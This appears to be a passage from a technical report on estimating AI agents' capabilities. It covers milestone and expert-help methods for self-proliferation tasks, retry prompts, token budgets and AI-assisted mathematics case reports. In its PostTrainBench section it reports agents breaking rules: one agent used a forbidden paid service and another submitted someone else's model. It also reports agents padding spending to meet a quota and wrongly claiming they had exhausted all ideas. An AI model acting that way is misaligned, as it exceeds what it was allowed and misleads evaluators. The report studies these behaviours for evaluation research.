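The milestone method counts only one route to the goal. In the scavenger hunt, at least 33 of the 100 full runs reached the right final answer without giving every intermediate answer correctly and in order. The hotel agent could likewise misdiagnose the bug, write a faulty fix, see a test fail on the spring stay and then correct its mistake. The milestone method would record a failure at the diagnosis stage, even though the agent can complete the task. Højmark and colleagues add that in a large codebase, an agent can often fix several bugs in any order, so a fixed sequence leaves out many valid solutions.

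Expert best-of-N has a more basic fault, because it counts even a perfect first choice as one bit of help, which halves the estimated success rate. The repeated doubling task has eight milestones, so eight perfect first choices give an estimate of 2^−8, or 0.4%, which matches the published estimate to one decimal place. GPT-3.5's actual success rate on the task was 96%.

Højmark and colleagues use this fault to argue that no formula can turn bits into reliable probabilities. Each trivial step added to an easy task, such as printing "hello world" at the end, adds to the bit count but barely changes the success rate. With enough of these steps, the easy task has as many bits as a hard one, although the agent is still much more likely to complete the easy one.

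They explain what the formula should have done with importance sampling, a statistical method for estimating rare events. The evaluator samples from a process that produces the event more often, then multiplies each result by a weight,

*w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*),

where *p*(*x*) is the chance of result *x* without help and *q*(*x*) is its chance with help. If nearly every action the model might take would work, the expert hardly changes anything and the weight should be close to 1. The formula allows at most 1/2.

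An action's position in the ranking is also a poor guide to how often the model would take it. The ranking uses the probability of the whole text, so it tends to favour short messages, and the same action can appear several times in different words. An expert who follows a plan that the model would soon abandon is also sampling from a very different process, and the formula can then underestimate the help. With 16 options, any choice counts as at most 8.09 bits, even if the model would take that action only once in 10,000 attempts.

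Højmark and colleagues also left failed expert runs out of the averages, because a failure would count as infinitely many bits. This raised the estimates, but they were still much too low.

These results rule out using the bits as probabilities. They are weaker evidence against Phuong's plan to track the number over time, because the researchers tested only one model on each task. If two models take the same steps on the same task, the extra bit per step affects both totals equally, so the difference between them might still be informative.

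### Forty failures and a bound of 1 in 2,700

For "Implement paper", Phuong and colleagues published an upper bound as well as an estimate. Ten failures at each of four milestones gave a bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance that one complete run would succeed. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, October 2026) examined what evaluators can infer from such a record about an agent that makes many attempts.

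The original bound is Bayesian. Phuong and colleagues assumed that the stages were independent and that every success rate from 0 to 100% was initially equally likely at each stage. They then updated on the failures and set the bound at the value that the overall success rate had a 97.5% chance of being below.

Most of the bound's strength comes from multiplying the stages. If the forty failures had been full runs, and the evaluator had initially treated all overall success rates as equally likely, the bound would be only about 1 in 12. The starting assumption for four separate stages is much more pessimistic, implying an even chance, before any run, that the overall rate is below 2.5%. With eight stages, that median falls to about 1 in 2,100. An evaluator can therefore get a lower figure just by dividing the task more finely.

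The bound also holds only if the agent has no other route to the goal and the prepared states are at least as favourable as those it would reach by itself. Multiplying the stage rates can also underestimate success when the stages share a hidden cause. Suppose an agent passes every stage in one session out of 20 and fails every stage in the others. Its true success rate is 5%, but multiplying the four stage rates gives 1 in 160,000. Forty separate sessions would have a 13% chance of all failing.

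Even if the bound is right, it covers only one complete run. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated, at 97.5% confidence, how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. An attempt here means one try at one milestone, except in the last row.

| What a failure costs the agent | Attempts covered by the forty failures |
|---|---|
| All progress so far | 169 by a formula, 185 by a computer-assisted proof |
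| Only that attempt | 10 |
| All progress, counting complete runs | 166 complete runs |

The gap between 185 and 10 comes from whether the agent can keep a lucky success after a later failure. If the success rate were 8.8% at every milestone, forty failures in a row would happen 2.5% of the time, so we can't rule out rates slightly below 8.8%. At that rate, an agent that loses all its progress after each failure needs four successes in a row and has less than a 0.6% chance of getting them within 100 attempts, while an agent that saves its progress needs any four successes and has a 98% chance.

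More testing helps much less when the agent can save its progress. With 20 failures per milestone instead of ten, the formula covers 2,427 attempts for an agent that starts over each time, but only 19 for one that keeps its progress. Many real tasks allow saving, since an email account or a half-written program is still there after the next step fails.

The reanalysis does not show that the original bound was wrong. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues decline to compare that bound with their own figures because the two are different kinds of claim. Their calculation also depends on assumptions that the forty runs did not test. It assumes that the agent cannot skip milestones or take alternative routes, and that no experience raises its chance of success at a stage above its rate from the prepared state. An agent that learns from its failures would violate the last assumption.

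### Stage-by-stage testing in 2025 and 2026

UK Government BEIS's *GDM Dangerous Capabilities* provides the ten self-proliferation tasks in Inspect, with full runs, milestones and expert best-of-N. It keeps the original 16 options for best-of-N and reserves expert help for milestones that an agent has failed ten times. By default, a person must also approve every action, so large numbers of runs take a lot of human time. The page gives instructions but no new results. Google's summary of safety tests in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) covers weapons, cybersecurity, machine learning research and deceptive alignment, but does not list self-proliferation as a separate area.

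Security researchers still test agents from prepared states, where part of the task is already done. In the full runs of *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), an agent has to find an input that crashes a program and then repair the flaw. In separate runs, it receives a crashing input and the crash log and only has to write the repair. Multiplying the success rate for finding a crash by the success rate for repairing the flaw gives an estimate of the full-run success rate, which can be compared with the measured one.

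| Success (%) | Finds a crash | Repairs from prepared state | Product | Finds and repairs in one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 24.9 | 82.3 | 20.5 | 19.2 |
| Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 18.1 | 77.4 | 14.0 | 10.6 |
| Sonnet 4.5, OpenHands | 9.3 | 68.9 | 6.4 | 5.4 |

Here the product is 7% to 32% too high. A likely reason is that every run had the same budget of $10 and 90 minutes. An agent that started from the prepared state could spend the whole budget on the repair, while the others had already used part of it to find the crash. Repairs may also be graded differently in the two kinds of run, so the comparison is approximate. But it shows that the milestone method can overestimate an agent as well as underestimate it.

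Other benchmarks calculate a success rate for each stage from full runs. *RangeFactory* (2026), which tests attacks across several linked computers, reports how often agents that reached one computer went on to a later one. These rates show where agents stop, but multiplying them only reproduces the measured overall success rate, so they cannot reveal a chance of success too small to observe. *RangeFactory* notes that separating the effect of harder later attacks from that of an agent losing track would require runs from a standard starting point. In *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed bad at reusing earlier results, but stage records showed that it had mostly failed to get far enough to have any.

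Some risk models use stage probabilities that nobody has measured. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) includes a prompt for estimating an attacker's likely success rate at one stage, given the hardest benchmark task that a hypothetical model can solve. These estimates are judgements, and their errors compound when several are multiplied together.

Højmark and colleagues recommended using better methods from rare-event statistics. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses one of these, importance sampling from an altered process, to estimate how often agents fail in ways too rare to find in ordinary runs. It warns that if the altered process seldom produces a kind of failure that matters in the original model, a few results can receive very large weights and ruin the estimate.

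### Could bits measure other kinds of help?

A common unit would let an evaluator compare an expert's choices with a written hint or a teacher's feedback. Hint length would not work as that unit. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), researchers gave models progressively longer parts of a worked solution, and for 68–75% of problems, models that succeeded with a shorter part did not reliably succeed with a longer one.

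The simplest candidate measure of a hint's value is log₂(*p*ₕ / *p*), where *p*ₕ and *p* are the agent's success rates with and without the hint. A hint that raises success from 1% to 32% is worth five bits to that agent. By this measure, the suggestions written by Labiad and colleagues' small model were worth about one bit, since they roughly doubled the share of problems solved within 128 attempts. The value depends on the agent as well as the hint, and would change with the number of attempts. The measure also needs a clear pass or fail. Ahmed and Khalil measured lamps per trial, so applying it to their results would first require choosing how many lamps count as a success.

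Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, offer a more detailed measure, which they use to train models that write hints. "Hint reliance" compares how likely the model is to write a particular successful answer with the hint and without it:

ρ = log P(answer | question and hint) − log P(answer | question).

A suggestion to try factoring an expression should lead to answers that the model might have written anyway, so reliance is low. A hint that supplies the factors should produce higher reliance. If *R* is the average over successful answers, in bits, Xia and colleagues' result becomes

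*p* ≥ *p*ₕ × 2^−*R*.

If half the hinted attempts succeed and average reliance is five bits, the model would succeed without hints at least 1.6% of the time. Hint reliance allows this calculation, which expert best-of-N lacks, because it is the logarithm of *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*), the inverse of the correct importance weight.

The guarantee is less useful for long tasks. If a hint makes each token of a 5,000-token answer 0.01 bits more likely, the total is 50 bits, and the guaranteed minimum is practically zero even if the model would often succeed alone. In practice, Xia and colleagues divide by the answer's length, which makes answers easier to compare but loses the guarantee. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which an outside evaluator may not be able to get.

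A hint's effect can also differ from the information in it. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) told three small reasoning models that a professor, a friend or a dog favoured one answer to a multiple-choice question. On average, the suggestion raised the log-odds of that answer by roughly the same amount whether the model had initially given it a 10% or a 90% chance. The effect varied widely between questions. Two of the models moved towards the suggested answer even when told that the source was 0% accurate. A unit based on changes in behaviour would count that shift as help whenever the suggested answer was correct.

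Bits can also measure what training adds to a model. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) uses them to distinguish training that brings out an existing ability from training that teaches a new one. These bits measure information stored in the model's parameters, so it would make little sense to add them to the bits in a prompt.

The ratio of aided to unaided success rates is therefore the most practical way to compare hints of different kinds, provided that the unaided rate comes from fresh runs with the same budget. The ratio has no finite value if the agent never succeeds alone.

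## Prompts that urge an agent to keep working

An agent's unaided success rate understates its ability if the agent stops while it could still make progress or uses its remaining attempts to repeat one answer. Evaluators often respond with a message asking the agent to continue. The resulting score may be fairer or inflated, depending on why the agent stopped and what the message contains.

### Spurious and real failures

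The case for such messages goes back to March 2024, when METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published guidelines for elicitation. The goal is to measure what a model could do after a plausible amount of further training and tool-building, since a developer, a thief or a persistent user might make those improvements after the test. Evaluators sort the remaining failures into three types.

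| Type | How to recognise it | Examples | What to do in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | One easy fix works on nearly every task | Giving up with budget left, submitting an unchecked answer, a software crash | Fix it and rerun, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | No obvious fix | Misunderstanding a technical concept, lacking a fact that only this task needs | Leave it as a failure |
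| Tradeoff | The fix for this task could cause trouble on others | Dropping an approach too soon, pursuing a hopeless one for too long | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on practice tasks and then leave it |

METR counts a failure caused by an agent's habits as spurious if an attentive person with no special knowledge of the task could spot and correct it. Suppose the agent working on the hotel bug submits a faulty repair with 90% of its budget unused. A reminder to check the work before submitting would suit any task, so failing to check is a spurious failure. The hint "Count calendar dates, not hours" helps only with this bug, so an agent that needs it has a real failure. Not knowing general facts, such as today's date or how the tools work, is also spurious because the evaluator can put them in every prompt.

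Giving up too early can fall under two of these types. Giving up on a task with budget left is spurious, but giving up on one approach too easily is a tradeoff, because an agent that never changes its approach may waste its whole budget on a bad one. A bare "keep going" can encourage an agent to persist with either the task or its current approach.

The procedure tends to produce high scores because evaluators may count a run that ended in a spurious failure as a success, without finding out whether the agent would have passed the next obstacle. That is reasonable for a safety evaluator, for whom underestimating an agent is more dangerous than overestimating it, but it would mislead a buyer. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

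In a companion experiment, METR measured how much elicitation raised agents' success rates on 195 tasks. A simple agent succeeded on 5% of the tasks with the raw GPT-4, which had only learned to predict text, and on 30% with the version that OpenAI had trained further and released in June 2023. METR then raised the rate to 38% by adding better prompts, more tools and a second model that chose among eight possible actions at each step, but this increase could be due to chance. The agents did not know their token budget, and their success rates had levelled off by the limit of 500,000 tokens per task. The experiment gave little sign that more effort would bring out much more ability in the models of that time.

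### Larger budgets at the UK AI Security Institute

Later experiments found larger gaps. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 points, or by 14 if attempts spoiled by a software defect count as failures. The worst scaffold, a simple default loop, also had different web tools, which may explain part of the gap. On these questions, the most capable Claude model gained the most from the structured scaffolds, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold.

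UK AISI's elicitation checklist, announced in July 2025, includes setting a baseline, running a pilot study, fixing egregious failures, preventing data leakage and reporting negative results. The last two requirements guard against evaluators who keep adjusting the prompt until the test tasks happen to go well, a risk that METR's categories leave open.

UK AISI's researchers then built a neutral retry message into a large experiment. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks. Agents could submit up to 999 times, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens. In one condition, the software replied to every submission, right or wrong, with "Your answer has been saved". In the other, it reported whether the answer was correct and ended the run at the first fully correct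 one. In both conditions, the same follow-up prompt invited the agent to refine its answer or try something substantially different.

The first condition is an unconditional retry, and the second adds a verdict and oracle stopping. Repeated submission improved results on every benchmark. The verdict mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam and on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. McFadyen and colleagues also added a guard that ended a run when a second model judged three submissions in a row equivalent. The guard saves money when an agent is stuck, but it also ends some runs in which a fresh start might have worked. This is one reason to run each task several times, as they did.

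A small token budget can hide a great deal of an agent's ability. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes 80% of the time. On cybersecurity tasks, the estimated horizon of the most capable models rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million. About 8% of the tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, however, every model's performance levelled off within the usual budget.

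UK AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether the difficulty of the tasks a model can solve has stopped rising as the budget grows. But an agent's results can also level off because it stops trying before it uses up its budget, in which case a larger budget does not help.

### What happened when software told agents to work harder

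*Inverse Rubric Optimization* (2026) introduced a task in which agents decide how long to keep working. The agent writes a prompt that a second model uses to write poems. A judge with hidden preferences rates the poems, and each rating uses one unit of a fixed budget. The agent then submits its best prompt and is scored on how the judge rates the poems it produces on new subjects.

In a follow-up in June 2026, the same research group tested ways to get more out of the agent. Claude Opus 4.6 was the agent, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the poems, and another copy of Opus played five judges with different tastes. With a larger budget, the agent used more ratings but a smaller share of the budget. The researchers tried four changes to the scaffold with a budget of 10,000 ratings.

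| Change | How it worked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Work harder" message | The software saved each submission and told the agent to keep improving it | The agent soon stopped buying ratings |
| Spending rule | The agent learned that the final evaluation would open only after it had spent 95% of the budget | It spent nearly everything, but gained little from it |
| Handover | Each submission ended the agent's run, and a new agent took over the files, the saved prompt and a summary | Among the highest scores |
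| Frequent summaries | The software condensed the agent's history every 40,000 tokens | Among the highest scores |

The "work harder" message followed every submission, good or bad, so it was an unconditional retry. In 13 of 15 runs, the agent eventually replied that it had reached a plateau or run out of ideas. It kept answering the messages but used no more ratings, leaving more than half of its budget unused on average. One agent declared its prompt optimal after using 3,400 of its 10,000 ratings.

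The spending rule produced activity without much progress. Late in the run, agents had the judge rate very large batches of poems from their existing prompts, apparently just to reach the required 95% of the budget. An evaluator who checked only spending would have concluded that the rule worked.

After the handover, a new agent with the same abilities and files found improvements, which suggests that the earlier claims to have done everything possible were wrong. Such claims, and the failure of a message telling an agent to try harder, are therefore poor evidence that the agent has reached its limit.

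A new agent may carry on where the old one stopped because a long record of failed ideas discourages further work, much as a failed program in the prompt encourages copying. A single agent with a budget of 1,000 ratings already used almost all of them, so the researchers imitated the handover by telling each of five successive agents that it had 200. Scores still rose, but the agents used about 2.4 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same number of ratings, and their progress per token was about the same. The restarts therefore seem to have helped by keeping the agents thinking for longer.

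The handover adds no outside knowledge and would work on other tasks, so by METR's standard the evaluator can credit the agents with the result, as long as the report gives the larger token count. But the new agents inherited notes, so they were not fresh runs. The experiment did not include a comparison in which independent agents shared the ratings and the best of their prompts was chosen, so the value of the notes is unknown.

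### Was it encouragement or information?

The researchers also tried adding advice to the first prompt. The most effective addition was a three-sentence note they called the learnability sentence. The note told the agent that it could learn the judge's taste from the ratings, that a prompt with a nearly perfect average of around 9 existed, and that a score of around 4 was far from the best possible. With a budget of 1,000 ratings, this note alone raised the normalised score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 0.133 to 0.412. It also helped Opus, which used no more ratings than before but gained more from each.

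The note can be read as general encouragement. It contains no information about what the judge likes, and the agent still has to design the experiments, interpret the ratings and write the prompt. METR's list of spurious failures includes wrong assumptions about task difficulty, such as deciding that a difficult task must contain a mistake. In the "work harder" runs, one agent called a prompt with an average rating of 4.1 the best it could find. If agents tend to settle for too little, the note corrects that habit, and 0.133 underestimates what GPT-5.5 can do.

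But the note also states a fact that only the evaluator could know. An agent facing an unknown judge cannot tell whether 4 is a poor score or the highest the judge ever gives. If the agent thought there was a one-in-four chance that a 9 was possible, learning that it was possible gave it two bits of information. The note also changes how the agent can interpret every later rating. An agent that averages 4 after reading the note knows that its current approach is wrong, while an agent without the note might take the same result as a sign to stop.

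The second reading fits the evidence better. The researchers also tried a long instruction to make a real effort that didn't mention the specific task. It brought no improvement, though they caution that a better version might have worked. METR's own test also supports this reading. Under that test, a failure is spurious only if its fix suits nearly every task, and this note would be false on any task where the best possible score is a 5. An agent that believed the note on such a task could waste its whole budget.

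The 0.412 is therefore a fair estimate of how well GPT-5.5 can search when it knows that a good solution exists, as it would if, say, a competitor had already built the product. The 0.133 is the better guide to a task where nobody knows whether a good solution exists. Two further arms would help to separate the readings. One would use a note without the numbers, saying only that better prompts might exist. If that worked nearly as well as the original note, encouragement would explain most of the gain. The other would use the original note on tasks where a high score is impossible, to show what the agent does when the assurance is false.

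### Do benchmarks give agents too little labour?

METR researchers made a broader argument about early stopping in June 2026. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, joelbkr calls labour "adequate" if the AI can use tokens until its performance levels off or, where cost matters, until it has spent more than a human would for the same task.

Three of the examples concern comparisons with people:

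- In PaperBench, where agents reproduce machine learning papers, researchers with doctorates scored about twice as high as the best agent, but had four times as long.
- WeirdML sets unusual machine learning problems that might take a person a few hours, or hundreds of dollars' worth of work, while agents spend a few dollars at most.
- In PostTrainBench, agents train a small language model for a particular test, and the official versions of these models cost far more to train than the agents spend.

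*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) also provides the clearest evidence of early stopping. Each agent had ten hours on one graphics processor, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically finished within two or three hours. For two other models, the paper reports average times at different levels of reasoning effort.

| Model and reasoning effort | Time used, of 10 hours | Score (%) |
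|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, medium | 0 h 53 min | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, high | 1 h 39 min | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max, low | 3 h 45 min | 15.5 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max, medium | 4 h 3 min | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max, high | 5 h 29 min | 17.2 |

Rank and colleagues tried raising the time limit to 20 hours but abandoned those runs because agents often stopped well before the tenth hour. They suggest that encouraging agents to use all their time could raise scores, since longer runs tended to score higher within each scaffold.

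That correlation is weak support for urging, because an agent may work for longer when things are going well. GPT-5.1 Codex Max also did worse at high effort than at medium, although it worked for almost an hour and a half longer. Rank and colleagues attribute this to its more frequent summaries of the conversation, the same technique that helped in the poem experiment. When they varied the time limit, Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving at about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to ten. More time would probably have helped some agents and not others. Rank and colleagues did not test a message telling agents to continue.

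Long runs can also pressure an agent to cheat. One GPT-5.1 Codex Max agent noted early on that the rules forbade it to generate training data with OpenAI's paid service. After hours of failed training, it did so anyway, probably because the rule was no longer in its context. Kimi K2.5 submitted someone else's finished model after its own attempts had failed. Urging an agent to continue until it succeeds might make this more common, so evaluators who use such prompts need to check how the agent got its result.

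The argument about adequate labour also relies on RE-Bench, METR's set of open-ended machine learning problems. Performance kept rising as agents got more attempts, although the METR researchers had expected it to level off. They took the best of many separate attempts, which works because agents can usually see their own scores on these tasks. Performance within a single long attempt usually did level off. RE-Bench therefore supports giving agents more fresh runs, which is different from telling one agent to keep going.

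Newer models have scored higher on PostTrainBench with the same limit of ten hours on one processor. The best agent in March 2026 scored 23.2%. In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported 32.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 in the Claude Code scaffold. A low score under a fixed limit may therefore reflect weaker skill as well as too little work, and only comparing scores across a range of budgets can separate the two.

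### How training changes the response to "try again"

An agent that keeps working may still repeat itself, depending partly on how its developers trained it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and becomes more likely to give the kinds of responses that earned a reward. The usual single-turn form rewards each answer separately, so the model never practises what to do after a mistake.

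Liu and colleagues, whose theorem links low variety to repeated answers, found that this training made several models repeat themselves more. After training, the share of new answers over several turns fell from 78.0% to 65.7% for a model with 32 billion parameters, and from 38.0% to 15.4% for one with 1.5 billion. Their own model also had this kind of training, and in 70% of its failures it repeated one wrong answer over all five turns.

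They then trained models on conversations of up to five turns in which the software replied to every wrong answer with a message such as "try again". Training rewarded correct answers less the later they came and penalized repeated answers. The paper reports success rates up to 14% higher than after single-turn training. On the main mathematics test, the gain within five turns was 5.5 to 10.9 percentage points for the five models, which had 1 to 7 billion parameters.

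Some of the largest gains came on multiple-choice questions, where avoiding repeats is enough to find the answer. On the general knowledge test MMLU, whose questions have four options, Qwen2.5-3B rose from 66.8% to 85.2% after mathematics training with retries. The rise is good evidence that the model learned to use the verdict, but little evidence of what the model knows. The model still used the verdict imperfectly, or it would have got every question right.

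The message itself contributed to the gain. Peak performance was more than 8% higher when the software sent an explicit "try again" than when it sent a blank message. This comparison may understate how much it helped to tell the model its answer was wrong. A new turn came only after a wrong answer, so a model could in principle have learned that a blank message meant the same thing. Models with retry training also did better on their first attempt, so not all of their advantage over five turns comes from better retries.

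*ReAPO*, published in October 2026, confirms that training with retries can stop a model from repeating its wrong answers. After a wrong answer in training, the software told the model that it was wrong and should reflect and try something else. If the second answer was right, it earned the reward, and the first got no credit for leading to it. The share of second answers that repeated the first quickly fell to almost zero.

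In a variant with unconditional retries, the model had to answer again even when it had been right. That variant used more tokens and was less accurate, which suggests that practice after known failures is more useful than practice at second-guessing.

*ReAPO* measures how much training with retries improves accuracy on first attempts. After this training, Qwen3-4B averaged 31.0% on seven mathematics and science tests, compared with 28.8% after ordinary training. Training with retries can therefore raise a score that an evaluator would count as unaided.

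A "try again" message may therefore barely help a model with single-turn training but considerably help one trained to respond to retries. If two models gain different amounts from a retry, the one that gains more may have seen more such messages in training. Both papers tested small models, and neither shows how the strongest agents of late 2026 respond.

### Does the wording matter?

Small changes of wording seem to make little difference when messages carry the same information. Liu and colleagues got similar results with several versions of their message, and in *ReAPO* a second retry prompt worked about as well as the first.

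In *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?*, Zheng, Decugis and colleagues (2024) made a more direct comparison on competitive programming problems. After a program failed the public tests, Llama 3.1 models saw the test results and one of four requests. They could write up to three programs per conversation. The table gives the success rates with a budget of three programs, of which the software submitted one, and with a budget of 300, of which it submitted 100.

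| Request after the test results (success in %) | 8 billion, 3 programs | 8 billion, 300 programs | 70 billion, 3 programs | 70 billion, 300 programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Give it another try" | 7.0 | 30.4 | 24.1 | 56.2 |
| Fix the program so that it passes the failing test | 6.7 | 29.3 | 25.2 | 55.7 |
| Analyse the results, then try again | 6.6 | 30.0 | 25.2 | 54.6 |
| Analyse the results, then fix the program | 6.3 | 27.5 | 24.9 | 55.9 |

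No request beat the plainest one by more than 1.1 points. The smaller model did best with "Give it another try" at both budgets. The larger model did slightly better with more specific requests on a budget of three programs, but slightly worse on a budget of 300. Zheng and colleagues see a tradeoff between repairing the current program and exploring new ones. Careful repair may work best with few attempts, but variety helps more with hundreds. The differences are small, and some could be due to chance.

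The amount of detail in the test results also mattered little. With three programs, the larger model solved 28.8% of the problems when it received only notice that its program had failed, and 29.5% when it also received the failed tests. Zheng and colleagues suggest that on problems this hard, the models usually lacked a correct method, so information about a particular bug helped little.

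## Case reports from mathematical research

Mathematicians who solve a problem with an AI model often publish an account of how they did it. Other people can check the proof, but hardly anyone reruns the model on the problem without the mathematician's messages to see whether it would still succeed. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, call research problems "single use", because once a solution is online, a model that can search the internet may find it. To judge how much credit the model deserves, readers have to check what each message told it.

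### Claude's Cycles

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved half of a problem that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had been working on for several weeks, as he reports in *Claude’s Cycles* (2026). The problem concerns *m*³ points, each labelled with three numbers from 0 to *m* − 1. Three arrows leave each point, one for each number, and each arrow raises its number by 1, with *m* − 1 going back to 0. The task is to find, for every *m* above 2, a way to divide the arrows into three closed tours that each visit every point once. Knuth had a solution for *m* = 3, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions for every *m* from 4 to 16 before giving the problem to Claude.

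Claude worked through 31 explorations, mostly short programs that tested an idea. Simple formulas and brute force failed. In the 15th exploration, Claude sorted the points into layers by the sum of their three coordinates. After the 25th, it concluded that random search could find individual solutions but no general rule. In the 30th, it returned to a solution from the 20th and noticed that the choice of arrows in each layer depended on only one coordinate. In the 31st, about an hour after the session began, it turned this into a rule that worked for *m* = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. Stappers confirmed the rule for every odd *m* up to 101, and Knuth proved that it works for every odd *m*.

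The table sorts what Stappers did by the kinds of help defined at the start of the report.

| What Stappers did | What it told Claude | Kind of help |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for a "general decomposition" for all *m* > 2 | The task, and perhaps that a solution exists | Task statement with slight urging |
| Told Claude to update a progress file after every program | How to keep records | Static guidance |
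| Repeated this after every two or three programs | That its records were incomplete | Static guidance again |
| Restarted Claude after random errors | Nothing, and some earlier results were lost | Partly a fresh run |
| Asked it to go on to even *m* | That the odd case was finished | A favourable verdict |
| Days later, suggested a particular solver for even *m* | A faster way to search | Targeted hint |

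The problem asked for a decomposition for all *m* above 2, which implies that there is one. It did not mention the solutions up to *m* = 16 that had convinced Knuth a general one very probably existed. But it left out exactly the case *m* = 2, which mathematicians had long ago proved impossible, so a careful reader could guess that someone had studied the small cases. Asking for which *m* a decomposition exists would have been more neutral. The clue probably helped little, because Claude soon found solutions for *m* = 3 by itself. The learnability sentence in the poem experiment revealed much more, since it gave the agent a score to aim for.

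The reminders to keep notes may have mattered more. Claude's decisive step used a result from ten explorations earlier, and restarts had already erased other results. By METR's standard, failing to keep notes is a spurious failure, because the same reminder would suit any long task. Claude therefore deserves credit for the construction, but the session is poor evidence that it would have succeeded unattended.

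Knuth's later analysis shows that a small mathematical hint could have revealed much of the solution. Claude's rule depends only on whether each of two coordinates and the layer number is 0, *m* − 1 or something in between. For *m* = 3, there are 4,554 ways to divide the arrows into three tours, and each extends to larger *m* by a rule of this form. In 760 cases, about one in six, the extended rule works for every odd *m*. An agent told what form the rule should take could have found one by testing a handful of the *m* = 3 solutions, but in Knuth's account, nobody gave Claude that hint.

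Claude did worse on the even case. It got stuck and eventually could not write and run its programs correctly, so Stappers stopped. In a later session of about four hours, Claude made some progress but spent much of its effort speeding up its searches. After Stappers suggested the solver, Claude could find solutions for particular values of *m* within seconds, but it still had no general construction.

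Another friend of Knuth's, Ho Boon Suan, then obtained a program for even *m* from GPT-5.3-Codex. He asked GPT-5.4 Pro to prove that the program "genuinely does always" work, and linked to Knuth's note for context. The model wrote a 14-page proof that Ho did not have to edit, and the full conversation is online. The prompt contains no step of the proof but does state that the claim is true, so GPT-5.4 Pro did not have to decide whether to look for a proof or a counterexample.

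### Aletheia's levels and interaction cards

Google DeepMind's Aletheia is a mathematics agent in which one part writes a proof, a second checks it and a third revises it. These steps repeat until the checker approves the proof or the attempts run out. In February 2026, Feng and colleagues used Aletheia to illustrate a scheme for reporting what humans and AI each contributed, loosely modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars.

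The scheme has three levels of autonomy. At level H, people supply the core mathematics and the AI's part is minor. At level C, both contribute something essential. At level A, the AI generates the core mathematics without essential human intervention, although people may still write the paper. A separate scale rates the importance of the result from 0 (negligible novelty) to 4 (landmark breakthrough). A "human-AI interaction card" lists the main human messages in order, with a short description of each response and a link to the raw text.

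One result at level A concerns eigenweights, a set of constants in arithmetic geometry. Its card has three human messages, each a request for the constants for a different type of group. Aletheia answered all three correctly, adapting its first method for the later two. The follow-up questions gave it little information, except perhaps that its first answer had been acceptable.

A result at level C concerns independent sets, which are sets of points in a network with no direct links between them. Gemini Deep Think, the model on which Aletheia is built, proved a first inequality outright. For a harder version, Aletheia supplied an outline with the crucial ideas and several intermediate results. The mathematicians Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo turned the outline into a complete proof, partly by using simpler arguments of their own.

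Neither card shows anyone giving the model a hint. The collaborative result is at level C because people finished the work after the model's last answer, so their contribution could not have helped the model. The levels are useful for assigning credit, but an evaluator who wants to know how much help the model received has to read the messages. On a third card, for work that extended a solved problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős, the message to Deep Think did contain mathematics, because people had stated and proved one generalisation themselves before asking for a more interesting one.

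The cards also leave out unsuccessful attempts. Lee and Seo's harder question was also given to other models, and only Aletheia's answer was useful, but this appears in a footnote instead of on the card. The eigenweights paper grew out of a wider test that produced no autonomous progress on most of the problems.

### First Proof: ruling out the expert

Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, aimed to test AI systems "without an expert in the loop". They published ten research questions they had already solved, withheld the answers, and gave the public about a week to try them. Their rules excluded human input that supplied a mathematical idea or helped the AI "isolate the core of the problem". In their own tests they allowed each system one attempt, with no replies or reruns, although they expected that more interaction would produce better answers. They asked participants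 to share complete transcripts but did not verify how independently the systems had worked.

Google's team set itself stricter conditions, which Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) describe in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*:

- The researchers pasted in the questions word for word.
- A fixed prompt, written in advance, had a model check each answer and format it.
- Nobody replied to the agent, even to ask what an unclear step meant.
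- Two versions of Aletheia tried every question, and experts chose the preferred answer to each.

Most of the experts consulted judged six of Aletheia's ten preferred answers correct, though on one question the vote was five to two. One version of Aletheia had four correct answers and the other five, so six is a pass@2 score that depends on an expert choosing the better answer after the fact. The team acknowledges that selection by experts can be a huge advantage and has little to do with an AI's ability.

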